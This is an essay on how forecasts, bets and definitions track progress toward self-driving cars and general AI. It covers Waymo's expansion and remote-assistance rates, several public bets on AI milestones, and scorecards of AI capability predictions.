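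In 2026, the answer depends on where the daughter lives. Waymo lets 13- to 17-year-olds hail its cars through an account linked to a parent's. According to CFi.CN's *Waymo开放青少年Robotaxi服务 家庭用户成增长关键* (2026), it extended this in December from Phoenix and Nashville to six more cities. A 16-year-old in central Phoenix might reasonably skip driving lessons, but one in rural Kansas still needs them, so either man could argue that he was right.

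The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) recalls in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that "self-driving car" used to mean a car that took you wherever you told it to, with no driver on board and nobody controlling it remotely. People mostly imagined owning one. Today the term usually means a taxi service that feels like Uber without the driver. The old idea combined at least four milestones: a driverless taxi in one mapped district, the same service in many cities, a private car that its owner doesn't have to supervise, and a car that can drive wherever a person could.

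People often confused self-driving in limited areas with self-driving anywhere. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have a million cars on the road the next year that were so reliable "that no one needs to pay attention". A journalist quoted in Brooks's *AGI Has Been Delayed* took this to mean Level 5. But an owner could also ignore the road in a Level 4 car that drove itself only on motorways in good weather. Musk's prediction failed on both readings, so the confusion did not matter in this case.

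Organisers can avoid the confusion by asking a very narrow question. Good Judgment's (2018) vehicle forecasting challenge asked how many times programmers would have copied Baidu's driving software on the code-sharing site GitHub by 30 March 2018. The answer was between 2,001 and 3,000. It is hard to see how that count could have helped anyone predict when they could stop driving.

### What the forecasts measured

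Metaculus forecasters gave a 35% chance to *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* (zavaindar, 2015), which resolved No. The title doesn't specify which of the four milestones it means, but that hardly mattered because the public couldn't use any of them at the time.

A later question, Metaculus' *When will these degrees of self-driving car autonomy be developed and commercially available?* (2020), has a separate part for each level. A copy of zavaindar's page from about September 2025 gives 20 October 2020 for Level 4, 15 April 2021 for Level 3 and 4 August 2029 for Level 5. The first two are presumably resolution dates. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020. A headline writer could call either Level 4 or Level 5 "self-driving cars", although their dates are almost nine years apart.

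The last estimate for *In what year will half of new cars sold in the US be fully autonomous?* (Anthony, 2017), which closed to forecasts in January 2020, was December 2031. Self-driving cars could be on the market for years before half of buyers chose one, since some buyers might find them too expensive or prefer to drive. Forecasters in 2020 must therefore have expected the technology itself well before 2031.

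The best-known bet is on Level 5. In March 2022 John Carmack, the programmer famous for the game Doom, bet Jeff Atwood, who co-founded the programming site Stack Overflow, $10,000 for charity. Under the terms in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* (Atwood, 2022), Carmack wins if by 1 January 2030 "completely autonomous self-driving cars meeting SAE J3016 level 5" are "commercially available for passenger use in major cities". A major city is any of the ten most populous in the US. Once the passenger picks a destination, the journey must require "zero human attention or interaction", except in natural disasters or emergencies.

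Waymo already operates in at least six of those ten cities: Los Angeles, Phoenix, Houston, Dallas, San Antonio and San Diego. If the bet had named Level 4 instead of Level 5, Carmack would have won more than three years before the deadline. The list of cities only determines where people must be able to get the car. Level 5 also requires that the car be able to drive anywhere, so a taxi that can't leave Los Angeles doesn't qualify.

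The bet could be hard to settle. A company might label its car Level 5, and no test could prove the label wrong. If the car sometimes got advice from a remote worker, SAE International would allow it, but Atwood could object that this was human attention. The creator of a Manifold market, *Will Level 5 self driving cars be available by (YEAR)?*, tried to remove some of the doubt by requiring cars that people can own and ruling out services in select cities. A trader then asked whether every state and every city would have to allow the cars.

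Atwood looks more likely than Carmack to win their bet. The Metaculus median of August 2029 falls five months before Carmack's deadline, which would make him a slight favourite, but that seems too generous to him because, according to Brooks, nobody was even claiming to have Level 5 at the start of 2026. Still, general AI models have improved so quickly at controlling robots this year that it would be rash to rule out a Carmack win.

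Brooks made his own predictions on 1 January 2018, mostly in the form "no earlier than". He put driverless taxis with fixed pick-up points in a major US city no earlier than 2021, taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028, and taxis that can pick up and drop off anywhere within an area no earlier than 2032. A prediction like this can fail only if the event happens before the stated date, and Brooks attached no probabilities, so his record can't be compared directly with a Metaculus forecast. But he did far better than the car industry. He lists 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017, 18 of them due by now, and judges that none has come true.

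Brooks's verdicts depend on what counts as driverless. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like the one he had predicted would arrive no earlier than 2032. He didn't count this as a miss, because remote workers help the cars. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a mid-2026 update, however, he decided that services with remote help could count towards the 50 cities. This is generous, because it makes his 50-city prediction easier to prove wrong. But the same rule would probably make his 2032 prediction wrong by eight years. His remaining defence is that Waymo chooses the stopping places and rarely drops him at his own house.

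In the same update, Brooks declared the 50-city prediction correct 18 months early. Waymo had been in five cities at the end of 2025, and he reasoned that it might double in 2026 but couldn't then quintuple in 2027. By September it was in 14. After roughly tripling in 2026, it would need to grow by a factor of about 3.3 in 2027 to reach 50. Brooks will probably still be right, since every city needs cars, depots and often permits, but his argument no longer rules out 50 cities. The result also depends heavily on how he counts cities, because several suburbs of Phoenix are among the 100 biggest in the US.

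| Forecast | What it measured | Date or probability | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| zavaindar | "Fully autonomous" cars, undefined in the title | 35% by 2018 | Resolved No |
| Metaculus, Level 4 | Driving under chosen conditions | October 2020 | Reached |
| Metaculus, Level 5 | Driving wherever a person could | August 2029 | Not reached |
| Anthony | Half of new US cars | December 2031 | Far off |
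| Carmack and Atwood | Level 5 cars for the public in big cities | By 1 January 2030 | Not reached |
| Brooks | Taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | About 15 cities |

### Waymo and its rivals

CFi.CN reports that Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities with Waymo service after Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened in September, and CFi.CN reported 15 in December.

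The number of cities doesn't show how concentrated the service is. The Last Driver License Holder's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026), a blog post relaying Bloomberg figures, puts the fleet at 3,800 cars or more. The San Francisco area has over 1,200 of them, Los Angeles over 900 and Phoenix over 500, while four of the newer cities have only dozens each.

The figure of four million monthly trips in that title is almost certainly too high. The blog started from 1.4 million rides a month in the San Francisco area and scaled that up by fleet size. But *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state regulator data showing only 1.53 million rides in all of California in September, the busiest month so far, and fewer in July and August. The 1.4 million probably included Los Angeles. California has about 55% of the cars, so if cars elsewhere are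 equally busy, the national total is around 640,000 rides a week, which is consistent with the "more than 500,000".

Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which Hubbard has comparable data. The regulator counts any contact, however minor, so the rate can't be compared with ordinary accident statistics, which leave out most minor collisions.

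A company that chooses which roads its cars use also has some control over its safety record. Waymo stopped driving on freeways on 19 May after several safety incidents and began returning at the end of July. A Level 4 service can take this sensible precaution, but a car sold as able to drive anywhere would have to be safe on freeways too.

Tesla's service is harder to assess. Brooks reports that its Austin taxis carried a safety worker in the front seat during 2025, and that the planned fleet shrank from 500 cars to 60 within a month. In mid-2026 he still described Tesla's taxis as having a person on board or in a chase car behind. He is a harsh critic of Musk, so his account of Tesla deserves some caution. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that Tesla's service area in Houston had reached about 250 square miles by late October.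 That is roughly five times the area Waymo served there in September. It is impossible to say which company is ahead in Houston without knowing how many cars Tesla runs there and how many of them have staff in or near them.

Other companies besides Waymo have started with limited areas. Amazon's Zoox runs cars with no steering wheel in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, and Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis within set areas of Chinese cities.

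### How often the cars need help

Brooks argues that services with remote helpers fall short of Level 4. The standard contradicts him, since it describes a Level 4 taxi getting remote advice on how to pass some roadworks. His argument is stronger when it concerns what companies led the public to expect.

He also wrote in January that Waymo's cars were believed to need help every few miles. The regulator's data suggest that they need it much less often. In the third quarter, Waymo's cars in California made 161,824 stops in which the remote team helped. This works out to 4.9 per 1,000 miles (about one every 200 miles), or about four for every 100 rides. The true rate of contact could be higher if staff also answer questions while a car is moving.

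A taxi company can handle these stops cheaply. There are about 73 an hour across the state, so if each one took five minutes, six people could handle the average load. The stops would be a nuisance for a private owner. A car driven 12,000 miles a year would stop for help about 59 times, more than once a week, and the owner would need a support centre on call. So Waymo could be close to running a profitable taxi business and still be far from having a car it could sell to a family.

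The average load is also a poor guide to how much help the cars need on a bad day. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across large parts of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many cars asked for confirmation at once that the answers came late and waiting taxis blocked the junctions. If 1,000 cars asked at the same moment, the six imaginary workers would need about 14 hours to answer them all. Waymo then updated the cars to handle outages more decisively.

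Some of the help Waymo's cars need has to be given in person. Brooks describes an app through which Waymo pays people about $20 for tasks such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. He also had to stand in front of a Waymo outside his house when it tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load hanging off the back. The same cars complete tens of thousands of ordinary trips a day, so their capabilities are uneven.

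### Does adding cities lead to driving anywhere?

Optimists can argue that Waymo will get to "anywhere" by adding places until it covers them all. They have plenty of support from the past year, when the number of cities roughly tripled while the collision rate in California fell. In January Brooks noted that Waymo had made no promises about cities that regularly get heavy snow, but by September it was in Denver, which is one of those cities.

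Sceptics think Waymo has built a taxi network that works because of detailed maps, support staff and carefully chosen conditions, rather than a car that can drive anywhere. Before launching in Germany, Waymo planned to map the launch city's streets and test with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). An American tourist, by contrast, can rent a car in Germany and drive off the same day. Driverless airport shuttles are a discouraging precedent, because adding more of them would not have brought anyone closer to a car that can cross a city.

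Dependence on people is a bigger obstacle to driving anywhere than dependence on maps, because somebody has to be available whenever a car gets stuck. Dependence on maps would stop mattering if mapping became cheap enough to cover every road and stay up to date. One of the examples of Level 5 in SAE International's standard is a vehicle that can use all mapped roads in the US.

The usual growth figures can't settle this. Rides increase when Waymo puts more cars on the same streets. Miles are a worse measure. In the third quarter, Waymo's California mileage rose 18% while rides fell 3%, and nearly half the miles had no passenger. Area can also mislead. The number of census tracts in Waymo's California filing more than tripled in one quarter, but Hubbard attributes this to a new permit, not to where the cars carried passengers. The number of cities is a better measure, but a company with enough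 money can prepare ten cities at once even if each takes as long as the first.

A more revealing measure would be the time from the first mapping drive in each new city to the first ride there without staff. If Waymo's software is learning to drive anywhere, the twentieth city should take far less time than the fifth, and eventually Waymo should be able to skip local testing. If each city keeps taking about as long, the expansion depends mostly on how much Waymo spends.

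Remote help per mile on newly opened streets would also be a good test. Waymo's service could have improved on familiar streets even though its overall rate in California stayed at 4.9 per 1,000 miles for two quarters. For example, the average would still be 4.9 if the rate fell to 4.4 on familiar streets but was 7.7 on new streets, which accounted for 15% of the miles. Waymo presumably knows the separate figures, and a forecasting question could ask for them if a regulator made the company publish them.

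Denver's first winter will soon provide evidence on whether Waymo can operate in snow. If Waymo keeps running there whenever human taxi drivers do, it will have removed one of the most important limits on its service, whereas shutting down at every snowfall would support the sceptics. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that San Diego and Tampa, which launched on the same day as Denver, opened to everyone in October. The announcement did not include Denver, possibly because of snow.

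So far the sceptics have the stronger case about driving anywhere, mainly because there is no sign yet that the cars need less help per mile. But many readers don't care about driving anywhere. For those interested in what will happen to taxi drivers in big cities, the limited service is already the outcome that matters, and even a delay of decades in reaching Level 5 might not save many of the drivers' jobs.

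For those readers, Metaculus' *When will 5%, 10%, and 20% of the US population have access* (2024) is probably the most useful of these questions, because it measures how many people have access to Level 4 or 5 driving instead of which level cars have reached. The September figures add up to about 1,600 square miles, and Waymo added nearly 250 more in October. At an assumed 5,000 residents per square mile, that area covers just under 3% of Americans. Reaching 20% at the same density would take about 14,000 square miles, which is less than 0.5% of the country's land, so all three thresholds could be met without any progress towards Level 5.

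## Two bets: any one milestone, or most of a list

Some forecasters avoid relying on a single milestone by putting a list of them into one question or bet. They then have to decide how many must happen, and that decision can change the forecast as much as real progress in AI would.

### All, any or some

A conjunctive definition requires every condition on its list, so it isn't met until the last one is. Both main Metaculus questions on general AI are conjunctive. A disjunctive definition is met as soon as any one of its conditions is.

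Suppose a list has four components, each with a 50% chance of arriving by some date. If they are independent, the chance of getting all four is 0.5^4, or 6.25%, and the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.5^4, or 93.75%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that all four arrive or none does, both chances are 50%. Most real lists are somewhere in between. If the components are equally likely to be independent or perfectly correlated, the chance is 28% for all four and 72% for at least one.

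An uneven capability profile widens the gap between the chance of achieving all components and the chance of achieving at least one in two ways. It lowers the correlation between components, because a system can do very well on one and very badly on another. It also makes some components much more likely than others, which widens the gap even if the correlation is perfect. For example, if four components have chances of 90%, 70%, 50% and 10% and always arrive in that order, the chance of at least one is 90% and the chance of all four is 10%.

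A rule that requires some of the list can be about as strict as an "all" rule or as lenient as an "any" rule. If each component independently has a 50% chance, the chance of at least two out of seven is 93.75%, the same as for at least one out of four. The chance of at least eight out of ten is only 5.5%, slightly lower than for all four out of four. Forecasters have made public bets on AI with both of these rules.

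### Two out of seven

In April 2022 a forum post claimed there was a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett, who had written the general question, and his fellow forecaster Tamay Besiroglu thought this was greatly overstated. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these seven things would happen by 1 January 2026:

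- A model, or a group of models, scores over 80% on every subject in MMLU.
- A laboratory trains a single model with more than 10^30 calculations, or with computing that would cost $1 billion at cloud prices.
- A model scores over 90% on MATH, a set of high school competition problems, without a calculator.
- A model solves over 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS with one attempt at each.
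- An AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, by Paul Christiano's criteria.
- A robot reliably washes dishes, unloads them from an ordinary dishwasher and stacks them in a cabinet, without breaking any and at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They would lose the bet only if at least two milestones were met. They offered even odds for 2026 and a version with a 2030 deadline in which the other side had to risk three dollars to win one. Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against their $500 on 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500 on 2030.

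The even-odds bet was worse for Barnett and Besiroglu than it looks. If the seven milestones were independent, the bet would be fair if each had only about a 23% chance of being met. Someone who gave each a 25% chance should have put the chance of meeting two or more at 56% if the milestones were independent, but at just 25% if they were perfectly correlated. The value of the bet therefore depended heavily on how correlated the milestones were.

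Several readers complained that the odds didn't test the post's claim. Someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance can, without contradiction, refuse a bet that is worth taking only if two milestones are more than 50% likely by 2026, or 75% likely by 2030. Barnett replied that all seven milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should find them very likely.

He also said he would be "genuinely baffled" if AGI could be imminent while robots still couldn't wash dishes and self-driving cars still weren't good. The original post's writer disagreed, and considered only the MMLU and APPS milestones likely in the future the post described. The writer thought an AI could be extremely good at software without the detailed understanding of video that driving requires. By late 2026 the evidence supported this view, since AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis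 while no company appeared to sell a car that could drive itself anywhere.

### What the loss showed

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December. No AI had clearly met any of the seven conditions when Barnett conceded. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but it could still have scored below 80% on a subject. *AI forecasting two years in* gives the best score on MATH at the end of June 2023 as 69.6%, far below 90%.

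Barnett therefore conceded on the basis of a forecast. He was also tired of early claims of victory. One reader had suggested that a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer might satisfy the $1 billion condition, and Barnett had to explain that only the cost of a single training run counted.

The MATH condition was probably the first to be satisfied. In May 2024 Google reported a score of 91.1% for a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specialised in mathematics. The terms excluded models that had trained on the test problems, and a reader cited a paper from that year as evidence that some had. Others replied that the paper's altered problems might just have been harder. An AI won olympiad gold in July 2025, which almost certainly brought the number of conditions met to two, so Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost the 2026 bet anyway, less than six months before the deadline.

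The MMLU condition, which had looked like one of the easiest, requires success on all 57 of its parts, including the error-ridden virology exam.

In a retrospective, Barnett criticized most of the milestones he had chosen. He estimated that about 80% of the MATH problems needed only routine calculation. Spending on training runs was already growing fast enough to reach the $1 billion condition in time, and most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives. He stood by only the dishwashing robot. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he said he would likely lose because he had overestimated how long AI would take and hadn't thought carefully about the milestones.

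However, Barnett denied that losing the bet showed the original post to be right. A reader argued that the bet had tested the three-to-seven-year claim, so Barnett should now expect AGI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett answered that it depended on what AGI meant. His median date for AI that does very well on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, while his median for AI that radically changes human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. In *Updating my AI timelines*, he gave other reasons for changing his mind. For example, using ChatGPT had convinced him that long chains of reasoning were much less of a barrier for language models than he had thought.

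Barnett was right that the loss was weak evidence for the post. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose dangerous AI has a 30% chance of coming, and the two milestones have a 98% chance of happening if it is coming and an 80% chance if it isn't. If the milestones happen, the 30% rises only to 34%, but if they don't, it falls to 4%. A list of easy milestones is therefore useful mainly when AI fails to meet them, so the bet could have badly damaged the case for short timelines but could hardly have confirmed it.

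### Eight out of ten

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for his scepticism about generative AI, made a bet with a much harder list. His opponent was Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier. They published the terms on 30 December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

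At those odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. If the tasks were independent and equally likely, each would need about an 89% chance of success. In January 2025, the 54 people who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him only a 17% chance of winning.

The terms leave much to the judges, who have to decide whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A task can count even if no company has tried it. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify.

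Nobody seems to have published a scoring of the ten tasks for 2026, so the last column below is a judgement about what the panel would probably say if it met now.

| Task | Best evidence by December 2026 | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about it | No close public test | Uncertain |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the text | No close public test | Probably feasible |
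| Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | No close public test | Uncertain |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score, but poor learning in a complex board game | Disputable |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Widespread use in courts | Probably feasible |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description | Exact copies of existing programs | Disputable |
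| Write Pulitzer-quality books | Trouble organising a single chapter | Not yet |
| Write Oscar-quality screenplays | None | Not yet |
| Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries | Proofs of famous conjectures | Disputable |
| Turn mathematical proofs into a form that software can check | 17 million lines of Lean for the Riemann hypothesis | Very likely feasible |

The last task has changed most. Marcus and Brundage softened it after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. The AI now has to formalise 20 papers from different fields that rely on results already in the formal libraries or provable from them in a few more pages. It must get all 20 right, so even a system that succeeds on 95% of papers would pass only 36% of the time. Still, it is hard to see how AI could help formalise a proof of the Riemann hypothesis but fail on 20 ordinary papers.

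Legal briefs are a good example of AI use growing faster than evidence of its quality. MIT Technology Review's *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) describes a study in which researchers ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 court documents. The share it flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026. This shows that people file AI-written documents, but it doesn't measure how persuasive the documents are. Still, a developer could have software check every cited case against a legal database, so a brief without invented cases is probably feasible within the allowed budget.

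The coding task is closer than it may look in the table. AI rebuilt a long enough program in MirrorCode, but it had the original to copy. Marcus and Brundage require the AI to work from a description in ordinary language or a conversation with a non-expert, which leaves much more room for misunderstanding. They also require the code to be "bug-free", a standard that almost no human programmer meets at that length.

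For the discovery task, Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Brundage could argue that these results are clearly comparable to Nobel-winning work. Marcus could answer that the task calls for "scientific" discoveries, that a mathematician worked on the Riemann proof, and that a proof nobody can read has not shifted a paradigm. The judges have broad discretion, so either man might win this argument.

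Book-length writing is the clearest weakness. According to ZURB's *Astra proved a 1999 math problem in Lean*, Nathan Lambert found in August 2026 that models could fix every sentence but couldn't organise a chapter. The threshold allows Brundage two failures, and the book and screenplay tasks may be those two. He would then have to win all eight remaining tasks. If he had a 90% chance on each and the outcomes were independent, his chance of winning all eight would be 43%.

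Soon after the bet, in Astral Codex Ten's *Links For January 2025* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander worried that AI might make a Nobel-quality discovery in 2026 but fall short of a Pulitzer-quality book, and that Marcus would then claim victory over the optimists. Missing the book alone wouldn't lose the bet, since AI could still do the other nine tasks. But Alexander was right that AI could lose despite making such a discovery, which he thought would put it at about the 95th percentile of most people's forecasts for speed.

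A reader of the bet similarly argued that writing prize-winning books and making Nobel-level discoveries would show considerably *more* than AGI. Marcus and Brundage agreed, probably rightly, that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence. A loss for Brundage would be much weaker evidence that AI lacked general intelligence. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of existing by the deadline, and AI would reach eight successes 40% of the time with AGI and 2% of the time without it. Reaching eight would raise the probability of AGI from 30% to 90%, but falling short would lower it only to 21%.

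### How uneven AI is

Marcus and more than thirty other researchers proposed a broader test in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They started from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built by analysing how human mental abilities correlate. They then chose ten equally weighted domains and adapted human tests to measure them.

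| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

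The total score doubled in two years, but three of the ten domains didn't improve. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, a combination that would leave a person severely disabled. Storing long-term memories includes, for example, applying a user's earlier corrections without a reminder.

These scores are old, and nobody seems to have published an update for 2026 models. The new evidence on learning is mixed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models struggled to improve at a complex board game by playing it. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. That suggests much better learning within a session, but doesn't show that the model would remember any of it the following week.

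The total also depends on which abilities the test includes. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the underlying psychological theory has sixteen broad abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. They did this because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the body. If all sixteen counted equally and GPT-5 scored zero on the missing six, its total would be 36% instead of 57%.

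### One common factor

AI looks much less uneven on other benchmarks. Clark describes Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which uses more than 40 benchmarks to place models on one scale. One number can summarise so many tests only because models that do well on one tend to do well on the rest. Epoch has also found that one common factor accounts for much of the variation between models' scores. If the milestones in a bet share such a factor, they should be reached closer together than independent ones would be.

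This doesn't contradict the ten-domain profile, because the correlation between abilities across models doesn't determine how each ability compares with the human level. Suppose every new model improves in all domains in perfect step, but models start far above people in knowledge and far below them in memory. One factor would explain all the differences between models, yet AI might pass a human level in knowledge ten years before it did so in memory. A question that required both milestones would then resolve ten years after a question that required either one.

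Correlations also can't reveal a weakness that every model shares. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, so this domain doesn't show which model is better. Benchmark designers have little reason to keep a test on which every model scores zero, so popular benchmarks probably leave out the worst gaps in models' abilities.

A bet depends on the correlation between the *dates* when AI will pass each item. The common factor is good evidence that a general slowdown would delay most of them together. It is much weaker evidence about an item that depends on something most benchmarks don't measure, such as breaking no dishes or keeping a reader interested for 300 pages. On Barnett and Besiroglu's list, for example, AI advanced on all the academic tests within about three years, while the dishwashing robot was still missing.

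### Thresholds and averages

A threshold such as two out of three works well when every item measures roughly the same thing and each has its own source of error. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes such a bet between Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus). Remmelt wins $25,000 if at least two of three things happen: OpenAI's annual revenue falls below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falls below $400 million, or Nvidia's quarterly revenue from data centres falls below $8.5 billion. Requiring two prevents a false alarm if, for example, a scandal ruins one company, and it is unlikely to miss a real crash, which would probably hit all three.

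Marcus and Brundage's bet gives equal weight to ten tasks that require different abilities. A system that could do every task except learning new games and understanding films would pass, while one that failed only at writing books, screenplays and obituaries would not. Many people would consider the second system more general.

A threshold also can't make up for strict conditions within each item. Alexander bet that image generators would correctly draw three out of five detailed scenes. This allowed two failures, but each scene had several small details that all had to be right. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* recounts how the judge accepted only two in January 2024, because the llama had no bell on its tail, the raven had no key in its mouth, and the astronaut wasn't quite holding the fox. Traders had given Alexander a 62% chance of winning that year, and some were furious.

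Averages avoid the sudden jump from fail to pass, but they let strengths hide weaknesses. A system could reach 90% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale without being able to store any new long-term memories. Their definition of AGI rules this out by requiring 100%, which a system can reach only with full marks on every ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) accordingly treats the definition as demanding parity across the whole profile. A forecaster who extends the line from 27% to 57% and on to 100% would be assuming that memory will improve at the average rate, although it hadn't improved at all.

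Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tried to fix the average by penalising imbalance, using a family of means with an adjustable exponent. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary average, 0 gives the geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores' product), and −1 gives the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. Averaging the results over all exponents from −1 to 1 lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (his figure for the total) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

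The idea is sensible, but the geometric mean is very sensitive to scores at or near zero. A single zero makes it zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 1% instead would give about 39%. If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0% to 30%, the ordinary average would rise by three points, but the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. A forecaster tracking the geometric mean would therefore see almost no progress for years before most of it appeared at once.

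Grading each part of a prediction keeps more information than marking the whole prediction right or wrong. Lee notes that the *State of AI Report* judges its multi-part predictions on every condition, not just the easiest. Of its ten predictions for the previous year, it marked two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. The five partly right predictions would have counted as wrong if every condition had to be met, and as right if meeting any one were enough.

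For a list like Marcus and Brundage's, the most useful forecast would be ten separate probabilities and an estimate of how strongly the tasks depend on each other. Readers could then work out the chance that AI does at least one, at least eight or all ten of the tasks, and those who care about only one task could ignore the rest. Anyone who wants a single number could require a minimum score on abilities they consider essential, such as learning and memory, and average the others. They would have to defend that choice openly, whereas people who use an eight-out-of-ten rule make the same kind of choice without having to explain it.

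## Scored predictions: precisely specified tasks and everyday outcomes

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra gave each of ten tasks a probability, which Marcus and Brundage's bet doesn't do. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she picked an easier and a harder task in each of five fields. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each harder one. If those probabilities were sound, AI would manage around four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones.

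By August, AI had settled so many open mathematical questions that Cotra went back over the whole list. Her review, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), describes where things stood on 13 August.

| Field | 80% task | Status | 20% task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
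| Video | Make a coherent 4-minute video | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over 10 minutes | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as a classic | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

AI performance in mathematics was well ahead of Cotra's predictions, and performance on both kinds of game task was a bit ahead. In June, Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play, which Cotra thought was close to a ten-year-old's time. At Slay the Spire 2, a new strategy card game, AI agents won six of ten runs on the easiest setting and none of 21 runs two levels up. The agents also used software built for that game, which Cotra's terms don't allow.

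Her prediction about video was roughly on track. Several start-ups appeared to sell what she had described, but the best examples she could find showed simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

Cotra's overall impression was that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, so a year's worth of expected progress was taking eight or nine months. She formed this impression with help from two AI models that disagreed about the birthday party. But progress also outpaced one of her numerical predictions. She expected the top score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to rise by 15 points in 2026, from 154 to 169. *The Epoch Brief* reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, a gain of 20 points with seven weeks of the year left.

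### Parties and weddings

Event planning was about on track. AI could perhaps organise the party, but the wedding was well beyond it. Cotra thought that AI had every component skill needed for a child's party, but she couldn't find a case of an AI organising one from start to finish. Fable guessed that it had happened without anyone documenting it. Cotra suspected that an agent might manage it if someone spent more on setting up the agent than a child's party is worth. AI may therefore have the ability without anyone having a reason to demonstrate it, as with the Turing test.

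The lack of an AI-planned wedding is better evidence that AI lacked the ability. People already pay wedding planners, so a company whose AI could replace them would advertise it, and Cotra was sure she would have heard about the first such wedding. She expected agents' poor reliability and judgement to matter a lot in a project of that size.

Konsel-Taylor (2026), in *AI can plan your dream event*, cites a September survey in which one in six travellers who had used AI recommendations said that the AI had sent them to a place or activity that didn't exist. A couple with 100 guests can't simply go somewhere else, as a tourist could. Konsel-Taylor also points out that resort photographs may not show that half the property is under construction. Konsel-Taylor has worked on corporate events and so has some interest in people not leaving event planning to AI, but a planner who can't visit the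 venue or talk to the caterer is clearly at a disadvantage.

### Why easily specified tasks come early

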